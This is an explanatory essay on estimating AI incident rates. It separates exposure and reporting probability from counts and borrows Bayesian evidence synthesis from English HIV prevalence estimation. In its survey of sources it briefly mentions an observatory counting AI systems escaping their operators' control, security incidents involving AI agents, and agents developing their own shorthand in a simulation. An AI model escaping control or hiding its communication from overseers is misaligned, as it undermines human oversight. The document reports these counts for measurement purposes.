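# Estimating AI incident rates from incident databases, registers, company reports and expert judgement with Bayesian evidence synthesis

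## What an AI incident rate is, and why counting reports does not give it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, such as a driverless taxi hitting a cyclist or police arresting the wrong person after a false facial-recognition match. An AI incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Ten collisions in one million miles is a rate a hundred times higher than ten collisions in a hundred million miles, although the count is the same.

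Nobody keeps a complete list of AI incidents, so researchers work from reports, meaning records of an incident in some source. Many researchers start with the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Members of the public submit press articles and other documents, human editors review them, and each accepted case gets one numbered entry, however many articles describe it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical review, gives the database's totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Until 2022 the yearly total stayed under 100.

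The database has kept growing since. *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly post by Atherton, an editor of the database, covered 101 entries (1153 to 1253) for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next edition counted 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026), and the edition for May to July 2026 counted 148. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached Incident 1828, so the database had gained about 210 entries in the three and a half months since July.

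Other collections also show increases. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor of news stories, whose monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which attackers reportedly used AI, has 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs an observatory for AI systems that escape their operators' control. It logged 158 events in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

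From these numbers alone nobody can tell whether AI became more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

### Three factors in one number

The reason fits in one line:

expected reports = incident rate × exposure × reporting probability

The reporting probability is the chance that an incident appears in a given source. It depends on both the source and the incident. A fatal robotaxi crash may have a high reporting probability in a news-based database, while a harmful chatbot conversation that the user never mentions to anyone has a probability near zero. The identity gives the expected number of reports, and actual counts vary around it by chance. Each incident counts at most once per source, so an entry in the AI Incident Database is one report even if forty articles cover the incident.

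*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which have some authors in common, set out the same three factors. Both borrow from epidemiology, where a rise in recorded cases may reflect more disease, more people at risk or more testing.

An invented chatbot shows how far the count and the rate can part.

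| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 25 million |
| Incident rate (per million conversations) | 20 | 10 |
| Incidents that happen | 200 | 250 |
| Reporting probability | 5% | 8% |
| Expected reports | 10 | 20 |

Reports double while the rate halves. The number of people harmed also rises, but only by a quarter, from 200 to 250, so the growth in reports overstates this increase too. The number harmed may matter more than the rate to a health service or a regulator, but it is a separate quantity.

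The same arithmetic applies to the real annual totals, which grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. If exposure and reporting probability both stayed constant, the incident rate rose by 55 percent. If exposure doubled and reporting probability stayed constant, the rate fell by 22 percent. If exposure grew by a fifth and reporting probability dropped by a fifth, the rate rose by 62 percent. All three scenarios produce the same two totals. More years of data would not help to choose between them, because each year's exposure and reporting probability are also unknown. Entry counts alone therefore do not identify the incident rate, in the statistical sense that even an unlimited number of them would not determine it.

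An incident rate also depends on what counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, which a definition based on actual harm excludes. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a September 2026 Axios story that reported tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. A count of all such events would far exceed the 362 entries for 2025, while a count limited to known harm would exclude most of them. A rate therefore needs a stated definition of an incident and a measure of exposure that matches it.

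### How much exposure and reporting move

These problems matter because exposure can change quickly. ChatGPT alone grew from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to about 850 million that December, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. Their main case study covers conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using company and survey figures, they then estimated that conversations with a harmful reply grew about 1.7-fold, while all relevant conversations grew about threefold. On those estimates, harm per conversation fell by over 40 percent. The comparison is rough, since only six of the twelve entries for 2025 concerned individual people, and they applied OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot. After allowing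 for errors of that kind, they gave "more use, less harm per use" a weight of 59 percent, which favours it only weakly.

Exposure can be measured properly for self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues found that monthly incident counts were flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. The drift was small enough to be chance (p = 0.274), so it does not show that the cars became safer. Even so, a flat count gives a different impression from a rate when mileage is growing. Dividing the count by miles removes only exposure from the identity, leaving the incident rate multiplied by the reporting probability.

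Reporting probability is harder to observe, but Atherton describes one way it changes. Stories about manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press, then work backwards through older cases that outlets abroad had ignored. The roundup for May to July 2026 therefore contains a cluster from Kosovo. The search made Kosovar incidents more likely to enter the database, whether or not harm there had increased. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency. The number of entries added in a period doesn't measure how many incidents occurred in it either, since at least 47 of the 148 entries added in those three months concern events from before 2026, one of them dated to January 2020. Press attention also changes, and an editor of the database told Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, that part of the recent rise reflects closer media scrutiny.

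Raw counts can show how an incident rate changes over time if the probability that an incident is reported stays constant. If a database records 5 percent of incidents every year, the 5 percent cancels when one year's count is divided by another's, and the change in the rate can then be calculated using exposure figures. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods instead of estimating levels. But nothing guarantees a constant reporting probability in a database whose editors follow leads where they find them. The mix of incidents also has to stay the same, because severe cases are more likely to reach the press. If incidents become milder, the average reporting probability falls even if journalists and editors work as they did before.

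Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports, with a better source, California's register of self-driving car collisions. A register is a list that some body is obliged or organised to keep complete. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The register recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together and 0 that they are unrelated. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late reporting, did not produce a significant match.

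The comparison shows that an analyst with only the news-based series could not have recovered the register's monthly movements, even though journalists follow this AI product closely. It does not prove that the reporting probability varied. The database series also included Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California, so the two series covered slightly different events. Counts between zero and four are also so noisy that the correlation would have been low even with a constant reporting probability.

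### Forecasting entries and estimating incidents

Forecasters want the rate because it can serve as a base rate, meaning how often a kind of event has happened in the past. They start from the base rate and adjust it for the case at hand. A rate can be applied to new circumstances. At 10 incidents per million conversations, a company that plans 40 million conversations should expect about 400 incidents, before adjusting for a better or worse product. A raw count can't be applied this way because it depends on last year's volume of use and press coverage. Comparisons also require rates. For example, comparing the safety of robotaxis and human drivers requires collisions per mile for each.

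Because the databases are public and their totals are easy to download, forecasters may predict those totals instead of the incident rate. This is legitimate, and anyone can check the results. A forecaster fits a growth curve to the totals up to some year, predicts the following years and compares the predictions with the entries that arrive. People who run a database need this forecast to plan their editors' workload.

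Even so, the question has to be precise. The AI Index gives 362 incidents for 2025, whereas TechRound (2026) cites a count of 346 by the news site Cybernews for the same year in the same database. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) notes that editors keep adding cases to past years, so a total depends on the day someone reads it. A bet on "the number of AI incidents in 2026" needs a date for reading the total and a rule on whether a 2024 event added to the database in 2026 counts.

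Estimating how many incidents occurred is a different task from predicting new entries, and there is usually nothing to check the estimate against. The California register is an exception. For voice-clone fraud or harmful chatbot replies, no complete list will become available next year. A model can therefore predict entries very well for years without making the incident rate any less uncertain. *AI Hacking Incidents* states that its counts show "what got noticed and written up".

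### Putting a number on what is uncertain

The reporting probability is rarely observable, so an estimate of the incident rate should include the uncertainty about that probability. Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty by giving every unknown a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the data are used, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. A credible interval is a range that contains the unknown with a stated probability, given the model.

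In its second year, the invented chatbot had 25 million conversations and 20 reports. An analyst who knows nothing about the reporting probability starts with a prior in which every value from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. A hospital then supplies ten incidents, collected without regard to press coverage, and two of them are in the database. The posterior for the reporting probability has a mean of 25 percent and a 95 percent credible interval from 6 to 52 percent. If the reporting probability is 52 percent, the 20 reports correspond to about 39 incidents, or 1.5 per million conversations. If it is 6 percent, they correspond to about 330 incidents, or 13 per million. The true rate in the example was 10 per million. The range spans a factor of nearly nine, and it does not include the chance variation in the 20 reports.

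The prior matters when there are so few data. Another analyst might begin with a prior equivalent to twenty earlier cases, one of them reported, which gives a prior mean of 5 percent. After the same ten hospital cases, that analyst's posterior mean is 10 percent instead of 25, and the implied number of incidents is about 200 instead of 80. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and with a thousand hospital cases their estimates would be almost the same.

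Often there are several types of incident, some with decent data and some with hardly any. A hierarchical model treats their rates, or their reporting probabilities, as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with them. Suppose checks of this kind found 20 of 100 fraud cases in the database, 30 of 100 robotaxi collisions, and none of 2 self-harm cases. Using the self-harm cases alone, we would estimate their reporting probability as zero. A hierarchical model moves that estimate towards the 20 to 30 percent seen for the other types. This helps if the types resemble one another. If people conceal self-harm far more than fraud, the estimate will be too high, and two cases are too few to correct it.

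Epidemiologists in England use tools of this sort to estimate how many people live with HIV, including those who have no diagnosis and so appear on no patient register. They use an evidence synthesis, a single statistical model that estimates a quantity from several sources, in their case surveys, registers and expert beliefs. No published study appears to have applied the whole method to AI incidents, although both groups that set out the three factors have built parts of what it would need. Adding sources might help estimate the missing reporting probability. But extra sources help most when each adds new information, and collections of AI incidents often draw on the same news stories and define an incident differently. It is therefore unclear whether a method built for HIV can supply the missing rate when its sources are not independent samples.

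## How HIV prevalence is estimated from surveys, registers and expert beliefs

HIV often causes no symptoms for years, so some people have it without knowing and are missing from England's national register of diagnosed patients. Estimating the number of undiagnosed infections is much like estimating the number of unreported AI incidents.

Epidemiologists estimate prevalence, the proportion of a group that has the infection at a given time. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2019), in *Value of Information*, set out the part of the English model that estimates prevalence among men who have sex with men in London in 2012. They built this version to find out which inputs cause most of the uncertainty. They give the counts, equations and priors, so a reader can follow the estimate from the raw data to the final total.

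### Group sizes and basic parameters

The model has three unknowns for each group of men. The share of London's men who belong to the group is ρ, the prevalence of HIV in the group is π, and the proportion of infected men who have a diagnosis is δ. If N is the number of men in London, then

diagnosed men = N × ρ × π × δ

undiagnosed men = N × ρ × π × (1 − δ)

Statisticians call ρ, π and δ the basic parameters. Few sources measure any of them directly. A register of diagnosed men, for example, gives a number that depends on all three. In an evidence synthesis, the statistician writes a formula for each source that links it to the basic parameters, then finds the parameter values that fit all the sources together.

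Combining sources makes it possible to estimate a number that none of them counted. Suppose a group has 10,000 men, a register lists 400 of them as diagnosed, and a survey with blood tests finds that 5 percent are infected. Then 500 men have HIV, so 100 must be undiagnosed.

Jackson and colleagues divide the men into those who attended a sexual health clinic in the past year, those who did not, and those who no longer have sex with men. They take the group sizes from the National Survey of Sexual Attitudes and Lifestyles, which interviews a random sample of the population. Of 824 men, 7 were in the first group, 38 in the second and 10 in the third, or about 0.8, 4.6 and 1.2 percent.

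The clinic group's share is estimated from only seven men, so it is imprecise. Starting from a uniform prior, the 95 percent credible interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.7 percent, a factor of four. London's total male population comes from official statistics and adds almost no uncertainty.

### The register of diagnosed men

The national register listed 8,390 men in London who had sex with men and had been diagnosed with HIV. A register can miss patients or list someone twice, so Jackson and colleagues add a bias term. They believe with 90 percent probability that the register's count is within about 3 percent of the true number, which would then be between roughly 8,150 and 8,650.

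De Angelis, Presanis and colleagues describe the general form of this correction in *Estimation of HIV Burden through Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2014). On a suitable scale, the quantity a source measures equals the quantity of interest plus a bias, and the bias gets its own prior. Experts who know how the register works can then state how large the bias might be and in which direction. The final credible interval includes the remaining uncertainty about the bias.

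The register did not record who had recently attended a sexual health clinic, so Jackson and colleagues use a separate database of new diagnoses to divide the diagnosed men between the groups. In that database, 630 of the 8,390 men (7.5 percent) were diagnosed at such a clinic in 2012. Other clinic attenders had been diagnosed in earlier years, so the attenders' share is at least 7.5 percent. The model's estimates of the number in each group are therefore very uncertain, but the register keeps their sum close to 8,390.

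### Undiagnosed men at the clinics

Clinics routinely offer an HIV test to anyone without a previous diagnosis. Their records for 2012 give the number of men who reached each stage.

| Stage | Men | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Visited a clinic | 35,121 | |
| Had no earlier HIV diagnosis | 34,187 | 97.3% |
| Received the offer of a test | 30,570 | 89.4% |
| Took the test | 29,529 | 96.6% |
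| Tested positive | 855 | 2.9% |

The 855 men now knew they had HIV. Any infections the clinics missed were among the 3,617 men who were not offered a test and the 1,041 who refused one. Nobody tested these 4,658 men, so the clinic records cannot show how many were infected.

Here Jackson and colleagues rely on expert belief. For men who were not offered a test, they assume that the odds of infection are between 0.5 and 1.5 times the odds among tested men. The odds are the number infected divided by the number uninfected, and at such low prevalence they nearly equal the proportion infected. For men who refused a test, they assume a prevalence at least as high as among tested men and at most 15 percent. They treat every value within each range as equally plausible in advance, using a logarithmic scale for the men who were not offered a test.

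The share of attenders who leave undiagnosed is then

(share without an offer × their prevalence) + (share who refused × their prevalence)

The table shows this calculation at the limits of the two assumptions and for a middle case, in which men who were not offered a test have the same prevalence as tested men, and those who refused one have a prevalence at the midpoint of their range.

| | Men | Infected, lowest | Infected, middle | Infected, highest |
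|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offer of a test | 3,617 | 53 (1.5%) | 105 (2.9%) | 155 (4.3%) |
| Refused the test | 1,041 | 30 (2.9%) | 93 (8.9%) | 156 (15%) |
| Total | 4,658 | 83 | 198 | 311 |
| Share of all 35,121 attenders | | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

In the middle case, 0.6 percent of attenders remain undiagnosed. The refusers make up less than a quarter of the untested men but almost half of the missed infections, because the experts allow for a much higher prevalence among them. Earlier Dutch research gives this some support, as it linked reluctance to take a test with a higher risk of infection. The ceiling of 15 percent is a judgement, and a higher ceiling would raise the estimate.

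### A check from 85 anonymous tests

A small anonymous survey provides evidence that does not depend on these beliefs. It covered 85 men who had attended a clinic in the previous year and had not been diagnosed with HIV before then. It was a convenience survey, so the researchers recruited men who were easy to reach instead of drawing a random sample. Four of the men (4.7 percent) had HIV.

That figure cannot replace the 0.6 percent directly, because it includes men the clinics diagnosed during the year. Men without an earlier diagnosis are 97.3 percent of all attenders, so 4.7 percent of them equals 4.6 percent of all attenders. Subtracting the clinics' 855 new diagnoses, which are 2.4 percent of attenders, leaves about 2.1 percent still undiagnosed.

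The estimate of 2.1 percent is almost four times the figure from the clinic records. The two would match only if about 16 percent of the untested men had HIV, more than five times the proportion among tested men.

However, chance could explain the gap. If 0.6 percent were correct, a survey of 85 men would find 2.6 infections on average, and four or more about a quarter of the time. The survey is also compatible with much higher values, since four positives out of 85, combined with a uniform prior, give a credible interval of about 2 to 11 percent for prevalence among the surveyed men.

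### Men who did not visit a clinic

Most men in the population of interest had not visited a clinic in the past year, so the clinic records do not cover them. For these men, Jackson and colleagues use the Gay Men's Sexual Health Survey, whose interviewers visited selected venues in London and offered anonymous HIV tests. Among men with no previous diagnosis, 20 of 493 clinic attenders tested positive, as did 20 of 452 men who had not attended.

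Men at these venues probably have a higher risk of HIV than other men who have sex with men, so their prevalence of over 4 percent is too high for the whole group. Jackson and colleagues therefore use only the odds ratio between non-attenders and attenders. The odds of infection were 20/432 for non-attenders and 20/473 for attenders, a ratio of 1.09. If 0.6 percent of attenders have undiagnosed HIV, then slightly more than 0.6 percent of non-attenders do.

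This works if the choice of venues inflates the odds by the same factor in both groups, because the factor then cancels out of the ratio. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same kind of cancellation when they compare AI incident reports from two periods. But if the venues attract unusually high-risk men among those who avoid clinics, and fairly typical men among those who attend them, the ratio will be too high, and none of the other London data would reveal the error.

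The ratio matters a great deal because the groups differ so much in size. The national survey implies that, out of 100,000 London men, about 850 attend clinics and 4,600 are men who have sex with men but do not attend. At the prevalences above, the first group has about 5 undiagnosed infections and the second has 28, so roughly six out of seven are among men with no clinic records.

### Two very different totals

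Jackson and colleagues combine the data and the priors using a computer simulation that draws many sets of values for the unknowns. Sets that fit both well are drawn more often. Each set implies a number of undiagnosed men, and the distribution of those numbers is the posterior.

With the clinic records and the strong priors about untested men, the posterior median is 804 undiagnosed men, with a standard deviation of 320. Jackson and colleagues then repeated the estimate without those priors. They gave the undiagnosed prevalence among attenders a uniform prior from 0 to 100 percent and let the 85 anonymous tests determine it. They still used the clinic records to convert the survey result, as in the calculation above. The median rose to 5,149 and the standard deviation to 3,280.

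The median increased more than sixfold, although the two figures for clinic attenders, 0.6 and 2.1 percent, differ by less than a factor of four. The uniform prior explains much of the remaining increase. With so few tests, values well above 2.1 percent remain plausible under this prior, and a rough calculation gives a median for attenders of about 3 percent.

The register lists 8,390 diagnosed men. If another 804 were undiagnosed, about 9 percent of infected men would not know their status. If 5,149 were undiagnosed, the share would be 38 percent. A health service might reasonably choose different testing policies in these two situations.

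The estimate of 804 has the smaller standard deviation largely because the experts ruled out high prevalence among the untested men in advance, so the smaller standard deviation does not make it the better estimate. *Implications for HIV elimination by 2030 of recent trends in undiagnosed infection* (2019), by a team that included some of the same researchers, uses a later and fuller model. It gives 3,226 undiagnosed men who have sex with men in London in 2012 (95 percent credible interval 1,765 to 6,216). That interval includes 5,149, but 804 is well below it.

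The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priors, because the later model also covers ages 15 to 74, uses data for several years and smooths the results across groups. It treats time differently too, as *Trends in undiagnosed HIV prevalence in England* (Presanis, Harris and colleagues, 2021) explains. A man diagnosed at a clinic in October was still undiagnosed in June if he was already infected then. The number undiagnosed in mid-year therefore lies between the number of infections that the clinics missed and that number plus all the infections they found that year.

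This rule gives a range of 0.6 to 3.0 percent of attenders when applied to the London clinic records, which includes the 2.1 percent from the anonymous survey. The choice of when to count an infection may therefore explain much of the gap between 804 and 3,226. Even with a medical test and a complete series of clinic counts, a detail of the definition can change the estimate several-fold.

### From a research method to official statistics

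Before evidence synthesis, epidemiologists commonly used direct methods, in which they multiplied the size of each risk group by its HIV prevalence and added up the results. De Angelis and colleagues point out that this requires a direct measurement of every size and every prevalence. Where one was missing, analysts made ad hoc adjustments, and they usually discarded sources that measured only a combination of the unknowns. These methods produced a single number without a proper statement of its uncertainty.

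Evidence synthesis has been the official method for estimating HIV prevalence in the United Kingdom since 2005. De Angelis and colleagues describe a version for people aged 15 to 44 in England and Wales in 2008, with 13 risk groups, three regions and 111 basic parameters. Surveys of pregnant women provided good information on women, but heterosexual men were covered by little data.

De Angelis and colleagues filled this gap with a hierarchical model. It assumes that the odds ratio between men and women is similar, though not identical, across regions and risk groups, so the data on women also inform the estimates for men. The data were too sparse to show how similar the ratios are, so the researchers assumed that only 5 percent of the regional ratios would differ from their average by more than a factor of 1.3. They acknowledge that they could not have identified some of the unknowns without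 informative priors of this kind.

The World Health Organization funded an application of this method to the Netherlands. In *Modeling of the HIV infection epidemic in the Netherlands*, Conti, Presanis and colleagues (2011) combined 194 data items to estimate 147 basic parameters for 2007. They estimated that 5,120 people in Amsterdam had HIV and that 885 of them (95 percent credible interval 512 to 1,521) were undiagnosed.

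Conti and colleagues also show how to use a source with a bias of unknown size. Blood donors have a lower risk of HIV than the general public, so the prevalence among donors is used only as a lower limit for the low-risk population. Official statistics omit undocumented migrants, so epidemiologists estimated that 10 to 20 percent of migrants from sub-Saharan Africa and 0 to 5 percent of those from the Caribbean were missing.

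The model includes some of these priors because earlier versions, with fewer or milder assumptions, gave very wide credible intervals for certain groups. A wide interval is a reason to look for more information, but not evidence that a particular assumption is true. Conti and colleagues reported that some of their sources still conflicted after these adjustments, and recommended collecting more data on migrant women outside the main cities.

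*Changing Patterns of Undiagnosed HIV Infection in the Netherlands* updated the estimate to 2012 and found 24,350 people with HIV, 34.2 percent of them undiagnosed. Under the 2007 assumptions, the new data gave 25,150 people, 30.4 percent of them undiagnosed (credible interval 19.3 to 46.5). The difference between the two percentages is small compared with that interval, so changing the assumptions does not always have as large an effect as it did in London.

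The latest figures for England are in the UK Health Security Agency's *HIV Action Plan monitoring and evaluation framework* (2026). An estimated 114,000 adults were living with HIV in 2024 (95 percent credible interval 112,200 to 116,800), of whom about 6,000 were undiagnosed (4,600 to 8,900). Presanis and colleagues had estimated that the number undiagnosed among people aged 15 to 74 fell from 11,600 in 2013 to 5,900 in 2019.

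The similar numbers published for 2019 and 2024 can't be compared directly, because the agency changed the model in between. New survey data suggested that some risk groups were larger than thought, which raised the estimated number of undiagnosed people in those groups. The agency also accounted better for diagnosed people who had not attended care during the year, which raised the number diagnosed by around 5 percent. It then recalculated earlier years with the new model, and the estimated share of people with HIV who had a diagnosis in 2019 fell from the 94 percent published earlier to 93 percent. The new model's estimate for 2024 was 95 percent.

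There is no complete count to check these estimates against. A second model gives some support because it uses different data, mainly patients' counts of certain immune cells at diagnosis. The 2019 model's developers found that its estimates of undiagnosed men were consistent with the second model's. But the second model also depends on its assumptions. When the agency revised it to allow for migration, its estimates of new infections among gay and bisexual men fell to about half those in the previous report.

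### Conditions that make the method work

The method works for HIV partly because the population is well defined. Official statistics give the number of adults by age, sex and region. Presanis and colleagues assign each person to one risk group, using a fixed order for people who fit more than one. For example, a man who injects drugs and has sex with men belongs only to the group of men who have sex with men. They can therefore add the group totals without counting anyone twice.

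Known denominators are just as important. The 855 positive tests in London can be turned into a rate only because the clinics also recorded that 29,529 men took a test. The clinics also know how many men they did not test, which limits the error from a poor guess about HIV prevalence among them. If 15 percent of the 4,658 untested men had HIV, the clinics would have missed about 700 infections, or 2 percent of attenders. The guess matters more where refusal is common. Only 3 percent of the London men refused an offer, but in 2016, 27 percent of eligible clinic attenders outside the main risk groups declined a test.

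Clinics and surveys can also test for the same HIV infection, even in people who feel healthy. Because the infection lasts for life, a survey can find it months or years after it began. Many AI incidents are brief, and if a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, no later examination of that person will reliably show that it happened. An incident rate is also the number of events over a period, whereas prevalence is the number of people who have a condition at one moment.

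The register also covers most of the total, because about 95 percent of adults with HIV in England have a diagnosis. As a result, the credible interval for all 114,000 extends only about 2 percent either way, while the interval for the 6,000 undiagnosed people runs from 23 percent below the estimate to 48 percent above it. If the register held only 5 percent of cases, the total would be about as uncertain, in percentage terms, as the number of undiagnosed people.

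De Angelis and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the datasets together, which is correct only if the datasets are independent given the unknowns. A household survey, a clinic register and a set of anonymous tests come close to this because they are collected separately, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in another.

Researchers designed several of the surveys to find infections that routine records miss. They offered men a test whether or not a clinic had offered one, and recorded recent clinic visits and previous diagnoses, which the model needs to link the survey results to the clinic data. Even the survey of 85 men made a difference, because its four positive results were the only direct evidence of how many infections remained among London's clinic attenders.

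## What the AI sources record

The English epidemiologists could combine their sources because they knew how the numbers in each one were produced. To do the same for AI incidents, an analyst has to know who enters records in each source, what they count as an incident and how long after an incident the record appears. These details determine whether a source can help estimate the incident rate, exposure or the reporting probability.

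Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record, and pass it to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. The reporting probability is the product of the six pass rates. If half of the incidents passed each filter, only 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent, would reach the database. With a pass rate of 60 percent at each filter, 4.7 percent would, about three times as many. Modest differences in pass rates between types of harm can therefore produce large differences in coverage.

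A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking user easily passes most of the filters that keep incidents out of the records. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist covers the harm, and the lender replaces the model before anyone notices the pattern.

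### News-based databases

A small group of people sends most of the submissions to the AI Incident Database. When the database held 1,460 incidents, 123 named contributors had sent 84 percent of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some run keyword alerts and searches. Wei and Heim (2026) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors come from civil society. Companies and governments therefore contribute little, although they often know more about a failure.

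*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, an event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors normally leave out failed benchmarks, theoretical attacks and ordinary outages.

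The word "alleged" means that the editors record what public documents claim without ruling on whether it is true. Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded number as a hard lower limit on the true number of harms. That is too strong if only actual harm counts, because some entries are near misses and some allegations may be false. A model could account for this with a bias term like the one for errors in the HIV register.

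What counts as one entry also varies. One entry from 2026 concerns the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and another concerns one Canadian woman who lost $14,000 to a deepfake scam. Entries can also overlap, because the editors may create one for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a notable event within it. An analyst who wants incidents per user or victims per year has to read the entries and recount.

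In Atherton's list, delays range from weeks to years, and at least three of the entries added in the three months to July 2026 have no incident date. When the date of the harm is unknown, editors use the date of a lawsuit or of the first public report, which moves some older harms into later years. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page has a chart of reporting lag, measured from the incident to its first published report. An analyst also needs the time from that report to the database entry, because incident counts for recent years will be too low until editors add the backlog.

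The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of contributors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
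3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label among the articles decides the label of the event.
4. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and merges those that match.

An incident in the monitor is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harmed health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of the entries involved no harm. By mid-September 2026 the OECD site listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. One of the latest was a study of AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulated environment, a laboratory finding that the editors of the AI Incident Database would normally exclude.

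The monitor processes events one to four days after they happen, but later articles about the same event are likely to become separate entries. A fatal crash may be counted once in the week it happens and again when the family sues. The method also changed in November 2024, when language models replaced older classifiers. The OECD is reprocessing earlier events with the new method, but until it finishes, differences between counts from before and after the change could be due to the software. The current daily volume is also unclear, because the methodology page gives the average as both 10 and 30 entries.

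The monitor can also show incidents as a share of all AI news events, and that share has recently declined. It adjusts for the amount of AI news, which makes it a rough indicator of press attention but a poor measure of exposure. The share falls in a month with many product launches, even if the same number of people are harmed.

AIAAIC, an independent repository, uses the broadest definition of the three. According to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. Anyone can submit a case through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. Reviewers check each submission and are particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a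 backlash. A public argument over an opaque algorithm can therefore count even if no one is proven to have been harmed. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classified the causes and consequences of 202 privacy and ethics cases from the repository. The repository suits that kind of study, but anyone using it to estimate a rate would first have to separate the harms from the controversies.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses software to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk. It adds no new incidents, so it has the same gaps as the database, as MIT's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges. Treating the tracker as separate evidence would count the same incidents twice.

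Its severity ratings could still be useful, because severe incidents are more likely to reach the press and a statistical model could give each severity level its own reporting probability. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested how reliable such ratings are. Two experts independently rated ten incidents on each of ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This is weak evidence that the models are accurate, because the experts' own agreement was low, and ten incidents are too few to measure a classifier's error rate. A statistical model that uses these ratings should treat them as uncertain data.

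News-based databases most resemble the HIV register of diagnosed patients, since both list cases that came to someone's attention. But a laboratory confirms each HIV diagnosis, and the register covers most people with the infection, so a news-based database is closer to a list of HIV patients whose stories appeared in newspapers. The AI Incident Database describes its contents as "public incidents". A count from any of these databases combines all three factors of the identity.

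### Registers of collisions and device failures

California's reports on self-driving cars come closest to giving a rate directly, because the same companies report both their collisions and their annual test mileage. If the reports are nearly complete, collisions divided by miles is close to the collision rate.

The collision reports include cases in which another driver hit a stationary self-driving car, so they cover more than the incidents that AI caused or contributed to. The annual mileage reports cover testing, while commercial robotaxi services operate under a different permit. An analyst has to make sure that the collisions and the miles belong to the same fleet, or the estimated rate will rise just because a company moved its cars from the testing permit to the commercial one.

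The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021 under a standing general order. The order covers cars that drive themselves and cars whose driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before it, and reports of serious crashes are due within days. NHTSA publishes the data with some details removed. In 2025 it relaxed the requirements for less serious crashes, so counts before and after the change are not comparable.

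The federal order does not collect mileage, so its data can help estimate the number of crashes but not the rate. NHTSA also warns that manufacturers learn about crashes in different ways. A car with a permanent data connection can notify its maker automatically, while the maker of a less connected car may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. The first maker will report more crashes even if both cars are equally safe. For supervised systems, the probability that a crash is reported depends on the equipment in the car.

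Medical device reports have wider coverage but weaker denominators. US rules require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE but cautions against calculating rates from them, because many events go unreported, a report does not establish that the device caused the harm, and nobody records how often doctors used each device.

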